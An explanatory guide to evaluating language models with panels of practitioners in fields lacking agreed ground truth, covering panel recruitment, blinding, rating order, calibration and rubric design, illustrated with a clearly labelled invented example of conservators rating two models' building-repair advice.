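# How to run practitioner-panel evaluations of language models in domains with no agreed ground truth

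## What it means for a domain to have no agreed ground truth

A practitioner-panel evaluation measures how well a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) handles professional work. Practitioners in the field rate the model's answers against written criteria. Evaluators use these ratings in fields such as psychotherapy, law or the repair of old buildings, where there is no answer key to score against and two competent people may give different advice on the same case.

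### Scoring with an answer key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One worker wrote a question, a short answer and a link to a web page that supported the answer. A second worker answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. Scoring is automated. Another language model compares the tested model's reply with the stored answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The simplest score is the percentage correct.

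A reference answer is a stored, written answer against which evaluators compare outputs. Ground truth is a stronger standard, an answer that counts as correct whatever the raters think of it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that ground truth may be unknown or contested for any given case and classify expert labels as proxies for it.

Even SimpleQA has a gap between the two. Wei and colleagues had a third worker answer 1,000 of the finished questions, checked the mismatches by hand, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later checked 1,218 of the questions against further sources and removed 145 because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is nearly 12%, but it isn't comparable with the 3% estimate, because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions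 that leading models got wrong, and those are more likely to include questions with a faulty answer key.

One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying road or air. For another, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers. Wei and colleagues had written rules to keep such questions out. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that was backed by a source, would not change over time and could be known by the end of 2023. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of hard mathematical questions, had to supply a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer" and could not offer a proof as the answer. Most professional advice would not meet requirements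 like these.

### Working without one

Without reference answers, evaluators can't carry out the matching step or check the raters' accuracy. Wei and colleagues could estimate their own error rate because they could go back to outside sources. When six surveyors score an answer about a leaking roof, nobody can look up which of them made a mistake.

Evaluators can create a reference answer through a consensus protocol, a fixed procedure for turning several practitioners' answers into one. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on the files of patients with a blood cancer, used two people who answered each question about a patient independently. When their answers did not directly agree, a senior haematologist reviewed the same record and either chose one of the answers or wrote a new one. The haematologist also classified each disagreement by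 whether the answers were interchangeable, differed in ways that would change no clinical decision, or led to different treatment. This produces a usable answer key, but its answers to the contested questions rest on one doctor's opinion.

The alternative to an answer key is to have a practitioner panel rate the outputs directly. Practitioners do the work in question professionally, unlike lay users or crowd workers, and the panel's members are called reviewers. Each item they rate is normally one model's answer to one question. They use a rubric, which is the written set of criteria, scales and instructions. Each criterion is one quality, such as accuracy. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), fifteen counselling experts rated simulated counselling sessions on qualities such as empathy, with eight to ten experts rating each transcript.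 The study treats their combined ratings as a "professional comparison standard" but expressly not as error-free, and any panel can claim about as much for its ratings.

A model judge is a language model that rates the outputs of language models. SimpleQA uses one for the easy task of matching a reply to a stored answer. When there is no stored answer, the judge has to produce its own rating, and evaluators test the judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. But where reviewers have principled reasons to disagree, there may be no single correct rating to test the judge against, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

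### Four situations that look alike

"No agreed ground truth" can mean at least four different things, and a panel is good for something different in each.

Sometimes the ground truth becomes available only later. A model's prediction about whether a clinical trial will succeed can't be checked for years. *Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case along with predictions about legal appeals. A panel can judge whether the prediction takes proper account of what people know today about the drug and the design of the trial, but the panel's own view of the outcome, however confident, is only another forecast. The panel's work is still useful once the outcome is known. Groth and colleagues put the share of trials that end with a drug on the market below one in ten, so a model that always predicted failure would look excellent without having understood any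 of the trials. Research ideas pose the same problem when reviewers rate them before anyone has carried them out. In all such cases, evaluators should keep the ratings and compare them with the results when these are available.

Other questions have several acceptable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, contains one on metal fatigue that requires a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumes 10<sup>7</sup>. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that 10<sup>6</sup> is an equally standard choice, so a model that uses it is marked wrong however sound its reasoning. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) address the general problem in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. The usual score is the probability that the model's response matches the one stored label. They propose replacing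 it with the probability that the response falls in the "valid response set", which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the task. In their simulation, which used only randomly generated data and multiple-choice tasks, the usual score was too low, and the shortfall grew with the share of questions that had more than one valid response.

Here a panel can reliably list the acceptable answers and reject the rest. The guidelines for *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, similarly require question writers to document every scientifically equivalent route to a full score. The panel cannot identify a single best answer, because choosing among acceptable answers is a matter of preference. Asking reviewers whether they would accept a colleague's answer also helps. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators chose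 exactly the same labels for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the labelling task. After they corrected errors and marked which differing labels were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every task.

Practitioners may also hold different defensible standards, and then they would not accept each other's answers. Suppose the carving on a medieval church has weathered until nobody can read it. *Western and Eastern Building Conservation Philosophies* describes two often opposed schools. Restorers want to return the building to its appearance at an earlier date, and would recarve the stone. Conservative repairers do as little as possible and regard a conjectural copy as a kind of deceit. The Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings (SPAB) takes the second view. It rejects the argument that returning a building to its original form is possible and worthwhile, but grants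 that other approaches exist. The accepted principles are also in tension with each other. Conservators are expected to use like-for-like materials and to leave repairs recognizable as repairs, but a matching stone is hard to tell from the original.

Two conservators can know every fact about that carving and still disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among psychiatrists, whose ratings followed coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks. A panel can show how well an answer meets each standard and why, but it cannot decide between the standards. The result of a majority vote depends mostly on who was invited to the panel.

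Finally, the question may leave out the facts that would settle it. "How do I cure the damp in my living-room wall?" has no good answer until the reader knows how the wall is built. Traditional solid walls of stone or brick with lime mortar absorb moisture and let it evaporate, whereas modern walls rely on barriers that keep it out. RICS, Historic England and PCA's *Investigation of moisture and its effects on traditional buildings* (2022), a joint statement by UK surveying, heritage and damp-treatment bodies, lists what a surveyor should establish first, including the construction date, materials, ground levels, later alterations and use. If the question omits these details, one reviewer pictures a stone cottage and another a 1990s semi-detached house, and their ratings differ because they are judging advice about different houses.

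The missing fact may simply be the country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares osteoporosis guidelines. American doctors combine bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries includes about fifty more. A panel cannot invent the missing facts, but it can name them and judge whether the model asked for them. Whether the model asked is worth rating because *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask the user to clarify. The remedy is to add the facts and have the reviewers rate again. If they still disagree, the missing facts do not fully explain the disagreement.

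Other disagreement comes from unclear instructions, or from reviewers who get tired or misread the instructions. Harvey and colleagues list unclear instructions and reviewer error as separate sources of bad labels with separate remedies. They also warn against taking agreement as proof that a label is correct, because people who share a mistaken assumption will agree with one another.

### A guideline that many practitioners reject

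A published guideline may not work as an answer key, because official guidelines can disagree. Dentists, for example, have conflicting guidance on whether a patient with an artificial heart valve should take an antibiotic before having a tooth out. The antibiotic is meant to prevent infective endocarditis, a rare infection of the heart's inner lining with an in-hospital death rate of roughly 15 to 30%. Bacteria from the mouth cause a substantial share of cases. *Antibiotic Prophylaxis of Infective Endocarditis in Dentistry* (Bijoch, 2026) compares the official recommendations. The European Society of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommend the antibiotic for patients at the highest risk. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in the UK, advised against it in 2008 and since 2016 has advised against its routine use.

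*Perception Regarding the NICE Guideline on Antibiotic Prophylaxis against Infective Endocarditis* (Mohd Yunus, Nabil and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Malaysian specialists about the NICE position. Of the 277 who replied, 49.8% thought clinicians should follow it, 32.1% thought they should not and 18.1% were unsure. Among oral and maxillofacial surgeons, 54.5% were against following it. Only about a third of those approached replied, and Malaysia has had its own guideline since 2017, so the survey is weak evidence about British practice. But the paper also cites earlier work in which most UK cardiologists kept prescribing prophylaxis for high-risk patients.

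A model that gave the European recommendation would be marked wrong if the answer key were the NICE guideline and right if it were the European one. Each guideline is ground truth for what its own body recommends, but only one of two competing reference answers for what the patient should do. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI, warns that leaning on guidelines can produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate".

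Whether the antibiotic prevents endocarditis is a factual question that remains unanswered, because Bijoch finds observational evidence but no definitive randomised trial. People also disagree about what to do in the meantime because they apply different standards. According to Bijoch, NICE read the same evidence as everyone else but required proof of benefit before it would recommend the drug. A trial would narrow this disagreement but might not end it, because somebody would still have to weigh the infections prevented against allergic reactions and antibiotic resistance. Finally, a question that omits the country and the patient's heart condition leaves out facts that determine which advice applies.

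Reviewers could usefully check whether a model's answer reports each body's position correctly and fits it to the patient. *ARCagent* (2026) applies a similar test to a question-answering system for chronic fatigue syndrome, which should present both positions where British and German guidance conflict on exercise therapy. No panel could establish whether the antibiotic works, and its majority view on prescribing would depend on who was recruited, since in the Malaysian survey most microbiologists favoured following NICE and most oral surgeons did not.

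### An invented example: six conservators and two models

Suppose a heritage charity wants to know which of two language models, Model A or Model B, gives better advice on repairing historic buildings. The charity, the people, the models and all their scores are invented. The charity writes 40 repair questions and puts each to both models. Six conservators of historic buildings then rate all 80 answers on four criteria:

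- accuracy: whether the technical content and the recommendation are right;
- explanation quality: whether a reader could follow the reasons for the advice;
- verifiability: whether a reader could check the claims;
- instruction adherence: whether the answer does what the question asked, for instance by keeping to a word limit or to reversible methods.

The literature of the real profession suggests that the six will not always agree. *Masonry repair options and their philosophical ramifications* (2010) examines why two professionals can repair the same structure very differently. *Building conservation philosophy for masonry repair* argues that repairs can be better or worse defended, but that there is not necessarily a right or wrong answer. Designing Buildings' *Repairing historic buildings* notes that even the word "repair" is defined differently in the British Standard on conservation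 and the Burra Charter, an international conservation document. The profession has moved closer to agreement on damp, however. According to the RICS Built Environment Journal, the 2022 joint statement was the first time that leading organisations had agreed on principles for assessing moisture in traditional buildings.

The charity's questions vary in the same way. One is whether a particular lime mortar will last thirty winters on an exposed tower. Another is how to clean soot off limestone safely, which has several acceptable answers. Others concern a worn medieval figure that the owner would like recarved and a damp wall whose construction isn't stated. A few are plain matters of fact, such as whether a listed building needs consent before a builder adds permanent modern materials.

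## Choosing the practitioners and running the rating sessions

### Who belongs on the panel

The charity must first find its six conservators. Credentials are easy to check, but they show only that a candidate once met the profession's entry standard. The charity also needs to know whether each candidate still works as a conservator, on what kinds of building and in which region, and which school of thought they follow.

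Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, had clinicians rate replies to patients in an online course of therapy. Therapists had written half of the replies and a model the other half. The researchers wanted reviewers to be psychologists and doctors who were seeing patients and who knew either the illness or this form of therapy. Five of the 54 reviewers were not in practice, and those five tended to favour the model's replies. That group is too small to show much, and leaving it out barely changed the results, but organisers can easily ask reviewers in advance whether they are seeing patients.

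Specialty further limits who is qualified to rate an answer. Someone who has spent twenty years on roof timbers may know little about lime mortar, so the rating form needs a "cannot assess" option.

Raters need local knowledge when correct advice may be unusable. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on cases written by Kenyan nurses. They point out that a sound recommendation is irrelevant if a rural clinic doesn't have the drug. Their reviewers were six family physicians who had each practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years. Equally qualified doctors from London could have judged the pharmacology but would have had to guess which drugs the clinic stocked.

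A shared school of thought is harder to spot, because the agreement it produces looks like a sign of quality. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined a nine-member panel convened by the research organisation RAND to rate when it is appropriate to operate on an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 clinical situations, the vascular surgeons' ratings averaged 5.6 and the other panellists' averaged 4.3. The vascular surgeons' ratings were also close to the recommendations of their own specialty society. A panel of only vascular surgeons would probably have matched the society's guidance, and its ratings would not have shown that other doctors were more cautious. Other research on medical panels has also found that clinicians who provide a treatment tend to rate it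 more favourably than those who don't.

The counselling panel in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* came from one school by design. Its organisers recruited outside reviewers through Japanese networks for motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change. Every reviewer had to know the method and its standard scoring scheme. Such a panel is well placed to judge whether a session was good motivational interviewing, but a therapist from another tradition might disagree with it on the wider question of whether the session was good counselling.

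The charity faces the same risk. Six conservators who all share SPAB's views would probably mark down any answer that recommends recarving the worn figure, and their near-perfect agreement would hide the fact that restorers might have scored it highly. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, a study of spinal manipulation for back and neck pain, addressed this risk by recruiting both clinicians who used the treatment and clinicians who did not. The charity could likewise recruit at least two people from each school and record which school each belongs to.

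People who know a field well are not always good at assessing someone else's reasoning about it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a screening exercise in which candidates work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases. The organisers judge how thorough and disciplined the reasoning is, and do not require the candidate's answers to match theirs. This suits a contested field, where organisers who rejected candidates for disagreeing with them would end up with a panel that shared their views.

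### A cross-section or the most eminent

Whether to recruit a cross-section of the profession or its most respected members depends on what the evaluators want to claim. They need a cross-section to support a claim about the profession, such as "Conservators prefer Model A." If they want to claim that a model's advice would damage the stone, they need the people most likely to notice the damage.

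Some evidence suggests that experience helps reviewers notice errors. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave three doctors 70 questions about medication that a German hospital's drug information centre had received, each with one answer from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from the centre's physicians. The specialist with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers. The doctor with one year's experience found errors in 32, and the one with four years' in 23. The count didn't rise steadily with experience, and with only one doctor at each level, we can't separate the effect of experience from that of temperament. Nor did anyone check that every reported error was real.

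Choosing eminent practitioners also has drawbacks, because there are few of them, they have often trained one another, and some have stopped doing ordinary jobs. RAND's panels are a compromise. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, RAND chooses five academics and four practising clinicians, so that no specialty dominates. *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* notes that people accept a mixed panel's conclusions more readily, but that the panel finds it harder to reach consensus. That difficulty matters little to the charity, which wants to know where conservators differ.

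Even a balanced panel is not a random sample, so if four of the six conservators favour recarving, that doesn't mean two-thirds of the profession does. An organiser can get closer to a cross-section by setting a minimum standard, listing the schools and specialties to cover, drawing names from a membership register at random within each, and reporting how many people declined. Lamm and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts, and 33 of their 54 reviewers worked in Denmark.

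### Conflicts of interest

Reviewers who helped build a system or wrote one of the answers have a reason to rate their own work well. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tested a system for writing literature reviews, includes a usefully specific declaration that none of its three reviewers was an author, belonged to the authors' laboratory or a collaborating team, or had worked on the system, the manuscripts or the automatic evaluation.

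At the other extreme, *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) relied on a single reviewer, a coauthor who knew the study's aims and had helped define what to rate. The records do not show that the source of each output was hidden or that the order was randomised. The paper therefore claims no blinded comparison and uses the ratings only to help choose a model, which is about as much as they can support.

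In small fields, the only competent reviewers may already be involved in the study. Krichevsky and colleagues, whose three reviewers were all authors, argue that only people directly involved had the expertise the work needed, and that they had declared the double role. Declaring it warns readers about the bias but doesn't remove it. It is often practical to let such people review but exclude their ratings of items in which they have a stake. Lamm and colleagues let the four therapists who had written replies take part as reviewers, but discarded their ratings of their own replies and of the model replies paired with them.

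### Hiding which model wrote each answer

Reviewers may mark a text down simply because they believe a machine wrote it. In *Human or machine?*, a study of translation, texts labelled as human work received an average quality score of 13.67 out of 15, compared with 12.35 for texts labelled as AI work. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found no such penalty in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, where five hospital physicians were about equally satisfied with models' answers whether or not they knew the source. But the physicians had questioned the models themselves when they knew the source. For the answers with the source hidden, researchers had asked the questions, and the cases were different. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of hiding the source.

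Deleting the model's name is often not enough to hide which answer came from the model. Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled the answers, yet their reviewers identified the chatbot's answer in 98.6 to 100% of cases. Length may have helped them, since the median answer was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians.

That was a 2023 chatbot, and newer models can be much harder to recognise. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists the original abstracts of 15 papers mixed with abstracts that three current models had written from the same papers. All the abstracts had the same headings, and the models were told to write 230 to 250 words but often wrote more. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts, ranging from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 56.8% for GPT-5.5,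 and those who felt sure were no more often right. Abstracts are a rigid form, though. Lamm and colleagues' reviewers, who judged therapists' replies, a looser form, identified 63% of the model's texts and 79% of the human ones, often citing the humans' informal and uneven style.

Researchers can disguise style more thoroughly. For *AI in the Hot Seat*, a cardiologist reformatted the models' answers to resemble physicians' answers without changing the clinical content, and the researchers told 30 reviewers that they were comparing twelve trainee doctors. This probably hid the source well, but it misled the reviewers and kept them from seeing the text a user would see. The charity can't go that far because its criteria include explanation quality and instruction adherence, and rewriting would alter both. It can give both models the same word limit and put their answers in one template.

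The charity's reviewers know that every answer comes from a model, so the risk is that they learn to tell one model from another. If "B" always means the same model, a reviewer impressed by its first ten answers will expect the eleventh to be good. Assigning new random labels for each question makes the models harder to recognize. The charity should also ask reviewers at the end which answers they think came from the same model. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a comparison of exam questions written by ChatGPT and by nursing teachers, likewise left its question about the source until the quality ratings were complete, so that guessing couldn't affect the ratings.

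### Random order

The order of items affects their ratings, because an average answer looks worse after an excellent one and reviewers get tired. Hack and colleagues shuffled their abstracts once and showed every reviewer the same sequence. *Can AI Write MCQs?* did the same with its items. A single shuffle keeps versions of the same text apart, but all the reviewers see the same items last, when they are most tired, and averaging their scores can't correct for that. A separate shuffle for each reviewer spreads the effect across the items. Reviewers still get tired, so the workload still needs to be reasonable.

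### Calibration on held-out items

In a calibration session, reviewers practise together and compare how they apply the rubric, which exposes misunderstandings before they affect the results. In *Evaluating the reliability, quality, and readability of AI-generated patient education*, three orthopaedic specialists practised on sample answers that the researchers left out of the final analysis. Leaving them out matters because reviewers who have debated an answer can no longer rate it independently.

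During calibration, the conservators should settle what "verifiability" means and what a score of 4 looks like, but not whether to recarve the figure. If the organiser pushes them towards a shared verdict, agreement will rise because the session has trained them to agree.

### Rating alone, then talking

Reviewers should give their first ratings without consulting other people or language models. The reviewer instructions drafted for *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) forbid looking at a model judge's scores or using another language model in place of one's own judgement.

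Mwaniki and colleagues' six physicians worked in pairs. After an orientation on the rubric, the two members of a pair independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. If their scores differed by more than one point, they met to discuss them, and if they still couldn't agree, a third physician decided. If the scores differed by exactly one point, the lower one stood. This rule is cautious, but it gives an answer scored 4 and 5 the same final score as one scored 4 twice.

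Each physician had scored alone first, so the researchers could report how closely the pairs agreed. Weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 across the criteria and answer sources. These values are low, though kappa also tends to be low when almost all the scores are high, as the models' were.

The models outscored the clinicians on nine of the eleven criteria. On avoiding omissions, for example, the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68 and the clinicians 2.58. But the clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The clinicians were advising a nurse and could assume she knew the basics, whereas the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Longer answers can cover more, and the researchers accept that some reviewers may have guessed whether a clinician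 or a model wrote an answer.

In *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), two panels of eight physicians, one from a hospital in Beijing and one from a hospital in Lhasa, scored four models' answers to 80 questions about health at high altitude. Each panel discussed every answer before scoring it and gave one agreed score from 0 to 10 on each of four criteria, so the sixteen physicians produced two sets of scores.

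In a discussion, one physician can point out a dangerous dose that the other seven missed, and a reviewer who has misread the question can find out before the score is final. But a panel score of 7 could come from eight people who all thought the answer was worth 7, or from four who would have given it 9 and four who would have given it 5. It could also be the opinion of the most senior person in the room. A study by He and colleagues reports an intraclass correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 between the single scores given by the two hospitals' panels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good agreement between the hospitals, but it doesn't measure agreement among the eight people on either panel. The hospitals had also written the questions and reference answers together, so their panels may have shared assumptions before they began.

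Organisers can get the benefits of discussion and keep individual ratings by having panellists rate before and after they meet. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of cardiovascular preventive medication in older people*, panellists first rated 450 patient scenarios alone. At the meeting, each received a form showing their own rating and the median and spread of the panel's anonymised ratings. They then discussed the scenarios and rated them again. Agreement often rises between rounds, as McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) found in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, when Dutch heart specialists rated 1,126 reasons for surgery or angioplasty twice. It can rise because panellists learned something or because they gave way to others. With both sets of ratings, organisers can at least see whose ratings changed and ask them why.

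### Repeated items

To test whether each reviewer rates consistently, the charity can repeat eight of the 80 answers some days later under new labels. Large changes between a reviewer's two ratings of the same answer suggest that the reviewer's standards have drifted or that the reviewer is not paying attention. The test fails if reviewers remember what they wrote, which is more likely for unusual answers.

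The panels on spinal manipulation rated the same scenarios again more than two years later, this time at home. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* reports that panellists changed only 4% of their ratings for low back pain and 3% for neck pain. They had by then received new information about costs and patients' preferences, so some changes may have been deliberate. The figures are evidence of consistency only if panellists could not look up their earlier ratings.

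In a study by He and colleagues, panels scored four models. The researchers then connected the best one to four textbooks, waited two weeks and had the panels score the new system's answers. The median score rose from 7.63 to 8.00. But the second round contained only the new system's answers, so slightly more generous scoring could have produced the same rise as a slightly better system. Repeating some of the earlier answers in that round would have helped to distinguish the two.

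Lamm and colleagues also used a cruder check, a question that told reviewers which option to select. They excluded five people who got it wrong and one who gave the same response to everything.

### Workload and pay

Fatigue and long answers lead reviewers to skim. Mwaniki and colleagues' panel had about 3,000 answers to rate. If the three pairs of physicians split them equally, each physician read about 1,000 answers and gave about 11,000 scores in under four weeks. That workload makes fatigue a plausible cause of the low agreement, though nobody can tell how much it contributed. Lamm and colleagues tested their survey first, found that 20 replies took too long, and cut the number to ten.

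Pay varies widely. The organisers of the counselling panel paid outside reviewers 500 yen for each set of three transcripts. *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, a study of medical students' essays, paid each reviewer US$100, while Lamm and colleagues and He and colleagues paid nothing. An unpaid panel is likely to attract people with spare time or strong views about AI, and payment per item rewards speed. The charity would do better to pay by the hour. At six minutes each, 88 ratings take nearly nine hours, or six sessions of an hour and a half.

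### When practitioners join late or rarely

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*). The experts were teaching consultants and other experienced educators, who joined only at certain points.

The developers drafted the evaluation criteria before inviting experts to three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. In a single session, participants had to absorb the criteria, look at the chatbot's answers and review a model judge's scores for them. One said it took a while to work out what they were supposed to be evaluating, and another would have liked to see the criteria beforehand. Participants couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed, and the workshops led only to minor edits.

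The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations by reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score with a justification. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. The raters were then no longer a practitioner panel, although practitioners had helped write the rubric. The developers also tended to discount criteria on which most scores were perfect, because those didn't distinguish between the models. That may be sensible when choosing between two models, but it could remove a quality that practitioners consider essential.

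This was one team at one university, so it can't show how often such things happen, but it does suggest some simple precautions, such as sending out the rubric a week early and having two practitioners try the full task before setting the schedule. The experts also worried about where their knowledge would end up. One, who had been supplying example consultations for the project, remarked on handing over professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether the developers will use experts' contributions for evaluation, for training or in a finished product.

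## Writing the rubric and choosing the form of the ratings

### One criterion, written badly and then well

The charity's four criteria have only one-line definitions so far, and six conservators could read each line in six ways. Suppose the organiser's first draft of the verifiability criterion looks like this:

> Verifiability (1 to 5). The answer is accurate, well sourced and trustworthy. 1 = poor, 5 = excellent.

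The draft combines three qualities, so a reviewer who finds an answer accurate but unsourced has no obvious number to give. Accuracy also has its own criterion, so it would count twice. "Trustworthy" encourages reviewers to rate their general impression. The draft doesn't define 2, 3 and 4, and what counts as "excellent" depends on how demanding the reviewer is.

A second draft might read:

> Verifiability. List the claims on which the answer's recommendation depends. How many of them could the building's owner check, using only what the answer provides? Count a claim if the answer names a document and the relevant part of it, or describes a test that a surveyor could carry out. Ignore whether the claims are true, because you rate that under accuracy.
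>
> - 1: none of them
> - 2: some, but fewer than half
> - 3: at least half, but not the claim that would do the most damage if it were wrong
> - 4: at least half, including that claim, but not all
> - 5: all of them
> - Cannot assess: the subject is outside my field

The descriptions beside the numbers are called anchors, and every answer fits exactly one of them. Two conservators may still disagree about which claims the recommendation depends on, but the organiser can compare their lists to see where they differ. But under the second draft, an answer that makes a single claim and gives a source for it scores 5, however thin it is. Concrete anchors often have gaps like this, and the organiser will find them only by trying the rubric on real answers.

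### Who should write the criteria

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the study of the lecturers' chatbot, compared criteria from different sources. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor each wrote criteria for three requests in their field, such as advice on losing weight or a hint for an algebra problem. They wrote a first set after reading only the request, then added or revised criteria after reading three models' outputs. Five language models did the same.

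The experts used knowledge that wasn't in the request. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the values for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. A model's criterion, that the explanation should include a detailed assessment of the added sugars, nearly restated the request.

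Before seeing any output, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. The charity would want such a criterion for its damp wall of unknown construction, and a conservator is probably most likely to think of it.

Experts and models sometimes wrote conflicting criteria. After reading the outputs, a model added that a response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian added that it shouldn't use the term "glycaemic index". A teacher wrote that a hint should stop after the first step, but a model wrote that it should break down the steps that followed.

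Szymanski and colleagues' interview study was small, used models from 2024 and deliberately simple prompts, and didn't test whether anyone's criteria produced more reliable scores. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. Its benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Each request has a rubric of two to ten yes/no checks. Two annotators wrote checks independently, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

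For 100 randomly chosen pairs, two people with experience of evaluating language models picked the better response, once with the human-written rubric and once with a rubric written by Google's Gemini. They were 92.0% accurate with the human rubric and 61.0% accurate with Gemini's. When Gemini chose, it was 83.0% accurate with the human rubric and 54.0% accurate with its own.

"Accuracy" here is the share of pairs in which the evaluator chose the response that earlier human judges had preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The 92% means that people using a human rubric nearly always reproduced other people's preferences, but it doesn't establish that those preferences were right. Zhang and colleagues also selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs.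 The two people also didn't rate without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's rubric helped them a little or misled them.

The examples suggest how a rubric can mislead. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. Another user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the response to say so, while the model's rubric required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. A model-written rubric for the damp wall might similarly reward a confidently stated remedy over a question about how the wall is built.

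Across five methods for generating rubrics, the models reproduced 26% to 54% of the human checks, and more than half of the checks they wrote matched no human check. Some unmatched checks may still be sensible, since another person would also have written a different list.

Zhang and colleagues' senior reviewer kept only the checks on which there was consensus and removed subjective ones. This produces a clean benchmark, but if the charity did the same, it would lose the checks on which the two schools of conservators disagree. If restorers think an answer should consider how the figure originally looked and conservative repairers think it should consider how much old stone survives, the rubric should include both.

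### Pilot, revise, freeze

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, because seeing outputs changes people's minds about what matters, an effect researchers call criteria drift. Before reading any outputs, the dietitians in their study wrote no criteria about whether the text was understandable. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria. Experts in both fields studied also began to ask for bullet points, headings and encouragement after seeing outputs that contained them.

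Some drift is useful, because nobody can list in advance every mistake a model will make. One dietitian added a rule against recommending paleo diets and carb cycling because an output had just recommended them. But a reviewer who starts to require bullet points because the first answer had them is only rewarding that answer's style. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate useful drift from this kind.

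A pilot lets the organiser catch the useful kind early and keep the other kind out of the results. The charity's conservators would first write criteria from the questions alone. Two of them would then try the draft on perhaps ten answers to questions outside the main 40, with equal numbers from Model A and Model B so that the wording isn't fitted to one model's habits. They should note wherever they hesitated between two scores or wanted to record something the form had no space for. A criterion that the two conservators read differently needs new wording. If they understood it the same way but still disagreed about the answer, the wording may be fine and the organiser should leave it alone.

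After one or two rounds of changes, the organiser gives the rubric a date and a version number and freezes it, so that nothing changes once the main rating begins. Otherwise a score of 3 in the first week could mean something different from a 3 in the third. The organiser might also see the scores and unintentionally edit the criteria in favour of one model. If a serious fault appears later, the organiser can correct it and have reviewers rate every answer again on that criterion, or keep the faulty version and disclose the problem.

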